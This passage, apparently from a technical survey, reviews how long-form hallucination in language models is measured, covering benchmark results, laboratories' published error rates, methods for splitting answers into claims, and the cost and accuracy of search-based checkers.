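| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 93.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 61.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 93.0% | 24% |

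Search also helped the models describe their sources correctly, but about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a sound reference still failed. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. GPT cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read and summarise. This probably explains part of why Opus's failure rate was lower.

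Reasoning effort can matter as much as search. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The high-effort rate was almost ten points better than its rate with search at default effort. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. With more reasoning, the models also wrote longer answers with more claims and references, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

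In the three domains with citations, later answers contained more errors than earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, so some of the increase comes from models repeating their own mistakes. Coding errors became rarer, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to test when the models abstain. The models often declined to answer about invented paintings and research papers, but tended to guess about real ones that were obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has usually seen a few traces of an obscure paper, which makes it more likely to guess. If so, obscure but real subjects are a harder test than invented ones. The models abstained much less in long answers than in short ones.

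### How well HalluHard's checker agrees with people

Two postgraduate students extracted and labelled just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took them around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first.

| Agreement | Reference is correct | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
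| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| LongFact's checker with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a test on roughly 100 claims, and the researchers seem to have left out the claims the students disagreed on. Those were presumably the hardest, so the checker may do worse on a full set. It beat the OpenAI model on content by about three claims, which is too few to establish that it is more accurate, but it costs only about a third as much.

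The checker disagreed with the students on 12% of the content verdicts. If every disagreement were a false rejection, the real rate behind Opus's 29.6% on research questions would be about 18%, but the agreement rate does not show how many were. The students labelled no legal or medical claims, so the agreement rate may differ in those domains.

### Reports with citations

"Deep research" systems search the web for minutes at a time and write long reports with citations. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (April 2026) tests such systems on investment research. Between 10% and 20% of the claims could not be verified from the sources cited. One report stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gave the closing date as 3 November.

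Another report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Ansys's acquisition by Synopsys, a chip-design company, but cited a page that had apparently never existed. LongFact's checker would probably accept this claim because other sources confirm it, while HalluHard's would reject it.

*CompareDR* (2026), from November, gives each claim two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports it and one on whether all the available evidence does. The Synopsys claim could therefore fail the citation test and pass the factual one. The checker also has to distinguish a contradiction from missing evidence, so it must not count a claim as false because it cannot download a page. If a source supports only part of a claim, the verdict is "partial".

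*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes a system that scores each pair of claim and source from 0 (no support) to 2 (full support) and takes the mean. A report whose claims all had partial support would average 1, and so would a report with full support for half its claims and none for the rest. The system therefore also gives the share of claims with full support, which would be 0% for the first report and 50% for the second.

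### The laboratories' own figures

OpenAI regularly publishes factual error rates for its new models, but the tests change between releases. In August 2025, its rates for gpt-5-thinking in ordinary ChatGPT conversations were 4.5% by claim and 4.8% by answer. At the end of that year, the GPT-5.2 system card listed rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model, according to the website AIGazine. The first rate fell to about a quarter and the second rose by about half, so the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error must have changed. On the later test, GPT-5.2 Thinking had rates of 0.8% and 5.8%.

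Answers in the 2025 conversations were also much shorter than FActScore's biographies. OpenAI reports in a chart that gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, which implies about 7.5 claims in total and one wrong claim for every three answers. Only one answer in 21 had a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards use conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's mistakes. They report the share of the new model's answers that contain any error and how often it repeats the flagged mistake.

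In April 2026, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.5*. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

The 23% figure is ambiguous. If it means that each claim is 23% more likely to be correct, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct on these prompts, because the new share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant 23% fewer errors, in which case modestly longer answers are enough to explain the gap. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per answer and got 5% of them wrong, independently of each other. About 64% of its answers would contain an error. If a newer model made 23% fewer errors per claim but about 25 claims per answer, that share would fall by only 3%, to 62%.

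In its 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported slightly fewer errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. In September 2026, it reported substantially fewer errors for GPT-6 Astra than for Sol, particularly when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates are much higher than in normal use because the prompts come from conversations that had already gone wrong.

Choosing prompts this way can also favour the newer model. As thezvi points out, the prompts include known failures of earlier models but could not include any from the new model. Two equally accurate models could get different scores if only one had produced the original errors. A sample of conversations that OpenAI chose without regard to errors would be better for comparing models.

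OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster model that became ChatGPT's default in 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. If these figures count wrong claims per answer, part of the reduction could come from shorter answers.

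The year's most prominent hallucination figure, from OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, probably has little to do with long answers. The post lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. It also describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The ratio of the two scores is 2.9, so they very likely come from that test and measure errors about the models' own capabilities, not about facts in the world.

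The published numbers were also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not give the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot tell how much of such a change could be chance.

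Short-answer results cannot substitute for long-form scores. Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without search, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert questions, calculates a "hallucination rate" by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer fully correctly, including those it declined. A model with 90 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 4 refusals would have a rate of 60%, which cannot be compared with the share of wrong claims in a long answer.

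### Asking the same questions every day

Most of these benchmarks use each question only once, although a chatbot may answer differently the next day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff labelled the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They compared the answers with their own reference answers and judged them for accuracy, consistency, timeliness and use of sources.

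Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A claim-by-claim check can easily miss this kind of error. For example, patients pay for prescriptions in England but not in Scotland. If an answer says only that patients pay, a checker that finds an English government page may mark the claim as supported, and it won't check for the Scottish exception because the answer doesn't mention it.

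Twenty-two questions about British public life are far too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them repeatedly can reveal errors that a single answer would miss. Full Fact plans further reports over the following year.

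## Splitting an answer into claims

The number of claims in an answer varies widely with the method of counting, and the answer's precision can change with it. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several checkers on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE, the checker that Google DeepMind published with LongFact, used 94 claims per answer, or roughly one for every five words, while VeriScore used 34.

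A full decomposition selects the sentences that evidence could confirm or refute, splits them into claims, restores the context each claim needs to make sense on its own, and removes duplicates. FActScore's original prompt covers only the splitting.

### Thirty-three claims about Cambridge

Zhao and colleagues print one complete list of claims from WildHallucinations to show the drawbacks of FActScore's method. The list contains 33 claims from a model's seven-sentence description of the University of Cambridge. The first is "The University of Cambridge is a university" and the sixth is "It is a university". Three others are that the colleges attract visitors, that the buildings attract visitors, and that the colleges and buildings attract visitors.

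Such claims inflate the score slightly. If three of the other claims were false, the precision would be 30 out of 33, or 90.9%. Without the two claims that Cambridge is a university and the combined claim about visitors, it would be 27 out of 30, or 90.0%. Repetition can also lower a score, because a single mistake about the buildings would make two claims false.

Repeated claims seem to be typical of FActScore's prompt. For *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three of its authors rated the claims that four methods extracted from 25 answers, without knowing which method produced which list. FActScore's lists were as complete as the best of the others but scored close to zero for uniqueness.

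How finely a method splits a sentence matters more than a few duplicate claims do. The Cambridge answer states that the university has six schools and names them, but it names Humanities and Social Sciences twice and leaves out Arts and Humanities. The table shows three ways to split that sentence, assuming that the answer's other 31 claims are all true.

| Split | Claims in the sentence | Supported | Precision of the sentence | Precision of the answer |
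|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 1 | 0 | 0% | 31/32 = 96.9% |
| The number of schools, and the list of names (the published split) | 2 | 1 | 50% | 32/33 = 97.0% |
| The number of schools, and one claim for each school named | 6 | 6 | 100% | 37/37 = 100% |

With the finest split, the checker misses the mistake, because all five schools exist and no claim is about whether the list is complete. If the checker judged the answer sentence by sentence instead, six of the seven sentences would pass and the score would be 85.7%.

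Splitting an answer too finely can create errors. For example, Cambridge is, by the usual count, the world's third-oldest university in continuous operation. If this is split into two claims, that Cambridge is the world's third-oldest university and that it is in continuous operation, the first becomes doubtful because it no longer excludes older universities that have closed.

### Selecting what to check

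In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out that FActScore's prompt suits biographies but works badly elsewhere. It leaves pronouns in place, producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game". This does little harm when all the evidence is about one person or thing, as in WildHallucinations, but a web search for that sentence would lack the person's name. The prompt also extracts opinions, jokes and hypothetical examples, which then count as unsupported.

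SAFE adds steps meant to fix both problems. According to Song and colleagues, it uses FActScore's prompt with a short task description added, then has a model rewrite vague references and decide whether each claim is relevant enough to check. The extra steps are slow and expensive. Processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes with GPT-4, and the instructions for the last two steps alone cost about $1.70. The relevance step also removed some checkable claims.

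VeriScore selects, splits and rewrites in one step. Its prompt defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The model extracts claims from one sentence of the answer at a time. Its input also includes up to three sentences before that one and one sentence after it, so it can replace "she" with a name. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. When the answer responds to a question, the input includes the question as well.

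As one would hope, VeriScore extracted far more claims from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books (2.31 per sentence) than from GPT-4's short stories (0.03 per sentence, or about one per story).

Song and colleagues then compared VeriScore with SAFE on 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources that ranged from Wikipedia articles to stories. For each text, three people saw both lists of claims and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. Only 26 of the 360 judgments favoured SAFE's list, 19 of them marginally. All three agreed on 99 texts.

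The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, though. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out its relevance step, which would have removed some of the unwanted claims. They also had people judge the lists on the quality that VeriScore's prompt was meant to improve. Even so, the margin is so large that VeriScore's lists very probably contain less uncheckable material. But each person made only one overall choice per text, so the study does not measure how many checkable claims either method missed.

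### Restoring lost context

A claim can be checkable and still mean something different from the sentence it came from. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer saying that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewellery. SAFE's claim kept the fall in price but dropped the condition, so a checker would look for evidence of a coming fall that the answer never predicted.

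Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 prompts and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition, and 38% referred to something ambiguous. Another 6% had lost one side of a comparison, as when "faster than the old model" becomes just "faster". On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per answer and lost 1.24 links of time or cause between the answer's statements.

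So replacing pronouns with names would fix well under half of the incomplete claims. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) focuses on that part of the problem, adding only enough context to identify the person or thing each claim is about.

VeriFact adds a repair step after SAFE's extraction. Three language models look for incomplete claims and for words in the answer that no claim covers. A model then rewrites each incomplete claim and writes a new claim for each missing link. Individually, the three models agreed poorly with the annotators (average kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so VeriFact acts when any one of them flags a problem. Together they caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing links.

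This produces many false alarms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider them harmless because a complete claim should still be correct after rewriting. That seems a little optimistic, since any rewrite can change the meaning. They report 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method, and 37% fewer missing links than before the repair. More than half of the missing links remained, even though the models had detected most missing links in the annotated sample.

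Splitting the text into sentences too early can also lose context. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) applied FActScore's method to chatbot conversations, where a reply often makes sense only with the sentence before it. When they split each reply into sentences before extracting claims, as FActScore originally does, accuracy at detecting hallucinations on one dataset was 11.4% lower with DeepSeek's model and 4.4% lower with GPT-4o.

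Adding context also has risks, because the added words may come from the model that splits the answer. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) used a language model to judge the claims that several methods extracted from 200 LongFact answers. VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense alone (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua), but they followed from the original answer slightly less often than TriQua's (97.0%, against 98.5%). Reading the claims by hand, they found that VeriScore sometimes added details that were not in the answer. If such a detail is wrong, the tested model loses points for an error it did not make.

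As Magomere and colleagues describe it, *Claimify* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) first selects the content to check, then resolves ambiguities, and then extracts claims. Separating these stages makes it easier to see which one caused a bad claim, but each stage adds cost and delay.

### Large claims and small ones

Splitting an answer into small claims shows where an error is and makes it easier for graders to agree. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the same material and agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences, presumably because many sentences were partly right.

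In the same study, scoring by sentence instead of by claim gave scores 16 to 30 points lower across five models and two sets of questions. For example, in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72.3% of claims were correct but only 46.2% of sentences were. The two scores don't cover exactly the same content, since the claim score leaves out subjective claims and the sentence score includes every sentence.

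The ranking of the models hardly changed. It was identical on questions about science and geography, and on biographies only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, though they were within about a point of each other on both measures. So the size of the claims matters far more for estimating a model's error rate than for ranking models, as long as every model's answers go through the same splitter.

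A sentence in this study contained about five claims. If errors were spread independently, a claim accuracy of 72.3% would leave

$$0.723^5 \approx 20\%$$

of sentences free of errors. The measured figure was more than twice as high, which suggests that errors cluster in the same sentences. A claim-level score counts each error in such a cluster, while a sentence-level score counts the cluster once.

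The case against small claims is that some statements lose part of their meaning when split. Song and colleagues found a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship had solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. The sentence is easy to split into one claim about the victory and another about the reputation. Both claims could be true even if the victory had done nothing for his reputation, and the answer would then get full marks for a false statement.

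But a checker given the whole sentence may reject a true claim because it finds no page that makes the connection. Statements that make such connections are common outside biographies. The claims that VeriScore extracted from simple explanations of everyday questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims about people.

TriQua tries to combine the two sizes. It stores the core of each statement as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as dates and exceptions as separate "qualifiers". In the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, the year and the exclusion are qualifiers and the rest is the core. The checker sees the whole statement at once but marks which part is wrong. If only the year were wrong, TriQua would give two points out of three, while VeriScore would count the whole statement as one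 false claim.

Partial credit may not be appropriate when a population figure is attached to the wrong year, because the figure is wrong for the year given. It makes more sense for a statement such as "she won the medal in Oslo in 1951", where the medal and the city could be right even if the year is not.

TriQua also removes duplicates, which its method tends to create. Given a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there, it extracts one fact for each trophy and attaches the club to both. It then counts the club only once, so the sentence yields three pieces of information instead of four.

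Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared the resulting scores with FActScore's human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. With the largest version of Qwen3.5 that they tested, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, and VeriScore's by 9.0. TriQua's average difference rose to 8.5 points when duplicates were not removed, and to 9.2 when each fact was scored as a whole. These improvements are small, and the comparison favours fine splitting because the human scores are themselves based on FActScore's small claims. Human scores based on larger claims might have favoured VeriScore.

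### When splitting helps the checker

Several studies have tested whether splitting a text into small claims improves a checker's verdicts. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that splitting can make verdicts on short claims worse when the checker is strong, because mistakes in the splitting carry over into the verdict. It sorts these mistakes into lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner and colleagues, 2024) found that the splitting method affects later checking, and proposed measuring a split's quality by whether the original text supports the resulting claims.

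TriQua's developers got a similar result on short claims supplied with evidence. Scores here are F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a checker finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

| Method | Larger Qwen3.5 model | Smaller Qwen3.5 model |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker (subject, relation and object only) | 81.1% | 81.5% |

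Part of the reason is the rule for combining verdicts. In this test, a single rejected part makes the whole claim unsupported. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently of each other, a true sentence split into *n* claims passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.97^n$$

That is 94% for two claims and 72% for eleven, and both counts are realistic. When Magomere and colleagues split single sentences written by PerplexityAI, FActScore's prompt produced about eleven claims per sentence and their own decomposer produced about two. Their decomposer had an F1 of 73.2%, compared with 65.7% for FActScore's.

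A factuality benchmark normally has no such rule. A checker that wrongly rejects 3% of true claims lowers a precision score by at most three points, however many claims there are. The experiments are therefore most relevant to systems that must pass or fail a whole sentence or answer. They also give little indication of how much splitting helps when the checker has to find its own evidence, because TriQua's test supplied it. Splitting could help there, since a narrow claim may make a better search query than a long one.

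Splitting too little also causes errors. DyDecomp, a 2025 method, trains a model to decide when a text needs splitting, using the checker's confidence as the reward. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, it produced only 1.66 claims per text on average. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it correctly identified 94% of supported answers but only 8% of unsupported ones. Most of an unsupported answer is usually true, and Magomere and colleagues argue that a search on the whole text is unlikely to find evidence against the one false part.

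Their own method trains an 8-billion-parameter decomposer to suit a particular checker. The decomposer first learns from examples written by a much larger model. Training then rewards it when the checker's verdicts on its claims match human labels, and when another language model rates the claims as clear, checkable and true to the source. Across six test settings, it averaged 8.1 claims per text and an F1 of 71.8%. VeriScore's prompt produced about the same number of claims and scored 69.8%, while FActScore's produced 22.9 claims and scored 65.5%.

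Training on the checker's verdicts alone worked less well. The decomposer began to make fewer and larger claims, which improved its results on biographies but lowered them on general-knowledge answers from 68.6% to 64.9%. It had apparently adapted to one checker and one kind of text. When Magomere and colleagues substituted a different checker, even the fully trained decomposer did worse than an untrained one on the Copilot answers (18.7%, against 24.9%). This is a drawback for a benchmark because replacing an outdated checker could mean retraining the decomposer, and old and new scores would no longer be comparable.

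ElementCheck, by Wang and colleagues, leaves most sentences whole. A model lists the pairs of people, places and things that each sentence connects, and ElementCheck joins the pairs into a network. If the network is in one piece and no two items are more than three links apart, it judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each connection separately and rewrites any uncertain ones as fuller claims for a second search.

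On about 2,500 sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck was about as accurate as VeriScore at separating supported sentences from unsupported ones (73.8% versus 74.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). ElementCheck was better at telling contradicted sentences from undecided ones, and it had about half as many units to check. But the test scored verdicts on whole sentences, which suits ElementCheck because it doesn't split them.

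The network seems to contribute little. When Wang and colleagues chose the same share of sentences for the finer check by other rules, such as sentence length, or at random, accuracy stayed above 65%, compared with 66.1% for the network. Checking some sentences more finely may well be worthwhile, but nobody seems to have a good way yet to tell which ones need it.

### Agreement on where to split

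Two of the studies that directly examined splitting quality seem to contradict each other. In one, Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that their decomposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had extracted from 15 answers. Two of the researchers read the claims and found only one that misstated the answer. Thirteen claims needed surrounding text to make sense, and the model left out three claims.

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, found wide disagreement about how to split text into claims. They wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, covering pronouns, conditions and the word "and". Two people independently split three of the documents, and seven language models followed the same guidelines on a larger set. Even after several revisions of the guidelines, agreement varied greatly between the two people, between people and models, and between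 models. The people and models differed most in how finely they split sentences with "and" or "if", and in whether they repeated a condition in every claim that depended on it.

Both results can be right because the studies tested different things. Bouchard and colleagues checked whether each claim followed from the answer, while Schmidt and colleagues checked whether two lists matched. Their example is "The dog was brown and very tall". One person might keep this as a single claim, another might split it into colour and height, and a third might also add that there was a dog. All three lists are faithful and would pass the audit. But if the dog was brown and short, precision is 0% for the first list, 50% for the second and 67% for the third.

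The two studies also used different texts. The audit covered biographies and descriptions of things such as mountains and chemical elements, which contain mostly plain statements. Administrative documents are full of conditions about who may apply for what, and these sentences are the hardest to split. Approving a finished list is also easier than producing the same list independently. Both studies are small. Three documents and two people are enough to show that careful readers can disagree, but not how often they do, and the people who ran the audit were assessing their own decomposer.

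Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students correct machine-made lists of claims for 227 chatbot replies by adding, editing or deleting claims. On average, 75% of the claims that appeared in either of two students' final lists appeared in both. The replies were short, with about four claims each, but much of the agreement probably arose because the students started from the same lists.

FActScore's annotators also corrected a machine-made list, so the agreement rates in its human study describe verdicts on claims that had already been split. Settling the list first is sensible because it lets two people's verdicts be compared claim by claim. But the human score then depends on how finely the machine split the answer, and a checker that uses the same list can match that score closely even if another reasonable list would have given a score 20 points lower.

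## Finding evidence and judging each claim

The next step is to find evidence for each claim and give a verdict. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows the evidence that two checkers found for the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015.

VeriScore used the claim itself as a Google query and got ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet (the line or two of text that Google displays). The snippets gave growth rates for other periods, such as a forecast of 9.8% for 2015, so the verdict was "not enough evidence".

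Their own checker, FaStfact, downloaded whole web pages, split them into passages and selected those that best matched the words of the claim. One passage had a table showing sales of 297 million phones in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015. FaStfact labeled the claim "refuted", which matched the human label.

The verdict was right, but the reasoning was poor. The model rejected the claim because growth varied from 14% to 59% a year. A claim about annual growth over several years normally means the compound rate, which was

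$$\left(\frac{1423.9}{296.65}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 37\%$$

The same reasoning would have rejected the claim even if it had given the correct figure of 37%. The better evidence also did not change the score, because "refuted" and "not enough evidence" both count as unsupported.

### Stored documents or live search

FActScore and WildHallucinations check claims against stored documents, which makes the checks repeatable and avoids search fees. SAFE, VeriScore and FaStfact search the web instead, which covers far more subjects and includes recent events. However, search results change, so the verdict on a claim can change from one month to the next.

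Bang and colleagues argue for using live search when a test measures whether claims agree with current information, and stored documents when it measures whether a model departs from its training data.

The cost of checking claims with search adds up over a large benchmark. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, paid about a tenth of a cent per search and cite an estimate of two cents per claim for the whole check with an inexpensive model. At that rate, checking an answer with 30 claims would cost 60 cents, and checking the 3.3 million claims in WildHallucinations would cost $66,000.

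To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE with Wikipedia instead of Google. The number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with the number from the Google version, and the number of unsupported claims correlated at 0.82. The paper concluded that the change made very little difference.

This seems too optimistic. Longer answers tend to have more claims of both kinds, which raises the correlations even if the two versions disagree about individual claims. The correlations would also stay high if one version consistently rejected more claims than the other. The test used LongFact, whose subjects the web covers well, so it provides little evidence about obscure podcasts or small companies.

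### Snippets or whole pages

The web pages in Wan and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 words, and the snippets averaged 24. Whole pages contain more evidence, but they may not lead to better verdicts.

Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 claims that annotators could not settle from VeriScore's snippets. This settled only one, a claim about "Google Angular", a programming framework. The snippets did not mention that Google maintains Angular, but a notice at the bottom of one page did.

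Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence in their checker, ElementCheck, using GPT-4o-mini and about 5,000 sentences with human labels.

| Evidence | Second search | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 snippets | no | 94.5% | 16.1% | 55.3% |
| 20 snippets | no | 97.0% | 10.9% | 53.9% |
| Passages from 5 whole pages | no | 93.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
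| 10 snippets | yes | 88.9% | 52.0% | 70.5% |
| 20 snippets | yes | 90.7% | 43.2% | 67.0% |
| Passages from 5 whole pages | yes | 89.7% | 41.4% | 65.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and guessing would score 50%. It is more informative than ordinary accuracy here because about 80% of the sentences are supported, so a checker that accepted every sentence would be right about 80% of the time.

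Whole pages and twenty snippets both gave slightly worse results than ten snippets. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material in the extra text hurt the model's performance. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might be less affected.

The second search made a much bigger difference. Without it, the checker accepted more than 80% of the unsupported sentences. But some of the improvement may come from better queries, because ElementCheck rewrites the uncertain parts before searching again.

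### Searching more than once

SAFE searches several times for every claim. According to Wan and colleagues, a model writes a query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, up to a fixed number of searches. Another call to the model then gives the verdict. For an answer with *N* sentences, *M* claims and *q* searches per claim, SAFE needs

$$N + 3M + qM$$

model calls, including those that rewrite each claim and check its relevance. VeriScore needs only *N* + *M*, because it searches for the claim as written. With 20 sentences, 30 claims and three searches per claim, SAFE would make 200 calls and VeriScore 50.

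FIRE lets the model decide how often to search. The model first receives the claim without evidence and either gives a verdict or writes a search query. After each search, it receives the results and chooses again. If it reaches the search limit, it must give a verdict. Models often repeat their queries, so Xie and colleagues also tested a version that stops when successive queries or results are nearly the same.

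The FIRE paper tests its method on 631 claims from Factcheck-Bench, of which 472 are true. With GPT-4o-mini, checking all the claims cost $0.63. At the paper's price per search, that would pay for about 420 searches, so the model must have judged at least a third of the claims from memory.

It accepted 84% of the true claims and rejected 74% of the false ones. A precision score based on these verdicts would be about 69%, although 75% of the claims were true. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $146 and did only slightly better, accepting 86% of the true claims and rejecting 75% of the false ones.

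Xie and colleagues report that their checker was slightly more accurate than others on three further datasets, with model costs 7.6 times lower and search costs 16.5 times lower on average. But they left out any claims labelled as lacking enough support. Claims that evidence neither clearly confirms nor refutes are common in practice, and a checker would probably do worse on them.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares a single search with a FIRE-style checker that can search twice. It also reports the same model's accuracy when given the correct evidence.

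| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Up to two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Correct evidence supplied | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Letting the model search a second time produced six more correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck, so these samples are too small to establish whether it helps. Giving the model the correct evidence made a much larger difference, at least on AVeriTeC, where finding the evidence was clearly the main difficulty. On ClimateCheck, the model misjudged 29% of claims even with the correct evidence, so a better search engine would fix only part of the problem.

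### Fewer searches and fewer model calls

FaStfact saves money by relying on the model's memory for easy claims. It extracts claims from many sentences at once, up to a whole answer, and gives each claim a first verdict in the same step. FaStfact accepts this verdict if the label is "supported", "non-supported" or "irrelevant" and the model's probability for that label is above a threshold. If the probability is too low, or the label is "likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure", FaStfact searches the web and asks for a new verdict.

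Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a biography of the rabbi Chaim Malinowitz. The model gave a probability of 0.9 to its verdict that Malinowitz was an Orthodox rabbi, so FaStfact accepted the claim without searching. The model labelled the claim that he died in 2023 as supported, but with a probability of only 0.2. FaStfact then searched for evidence and changed the verdict to "unsupported".

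In GPT-4o's answers, FaStfact judged about two thirds of the claims from memory. When every checker used the same model, FaStfact used about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) developed VeriFastScore from VeriScore, replacing its many model calls with one. VeriFastScore still searches for evidence for the whole answer, using each sentence as a query and collecting all the snippets, about 186 per answer. A model with 8 billion parameters then reads the answer and snippets together and lists the claims with a verdict on each.

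VeriFastScore took an average of 23 seconds per answer, compared with 104 seconds for VeriScore, so it was about 4.5 times as fast. Rajendhran and colleagues report a speed-up of 6.6 times, perhaps because they averaged the ratios for individual answers. The number of searches per answer also fell from 23 to 14.

The task seems to require special training. When GPT-4o attempted it with three examples in the prompt, its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's, compared with 0.80 for VeriFastScore. But VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so agreement between them does not show that either is right.

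VeriScore was expensive at first. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 answers with OpenAI's models, or about $2.60 per answer. They then trained two small open models to extract and judge the claims. On one graphics card, extracting the claims from 400 answers took about four hours, and judging 10,000 claims took two hours.

### How often the checkers agree with people

Most of these checkers did well in their developers' tests. Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with human labels on 320 claims, giving the checker and the annotators the same search results. With GPT-4o as the judge, F1 was 0.84 for supported claims and 0.73 for unsupported ones. A small model they trained did about as well on supported claims.

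For VeriFastScore, one of the researchers reviewed 401 claims from 21 answers and found that 8.5% of the verdicts did not fit the evidence. About three quarters of these errors were false acceptances.

Wan and colleagues tested FaStfact on 400 answers from four models. Ten annotators agreed with 92.9% of its verdicts on whether a claim was supported, unsupported or irrelevant, but they were reviewing FaStfact's own claims and verdicts, which probably made them more likely to agree. The average score it gave the answers, which combines precision and recall, was 0.780, close to the 0.792 from the human labels. However, larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average. FaStfact scored biographies too high (0.677, against 0.522 from the human labels) and a set of mostly longer answers too low (0.774, against 0.889).

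Wang and colleagues later compared the checkers on most of the same answers, judging each sentence as supported or unsupported. The table shows their results averaged over the five sets of questions. SAFE, VeriScore and FaStfact all used GPT-4o-mini.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Sentences covered | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 98.5% | 55.3% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 84.7% | 69.5% |
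| VeriFastScore | 19.6 | 84.8% | 66.9% |
| FaStfact | 4.7 (page downloads) | 79.8% | 61.9% |

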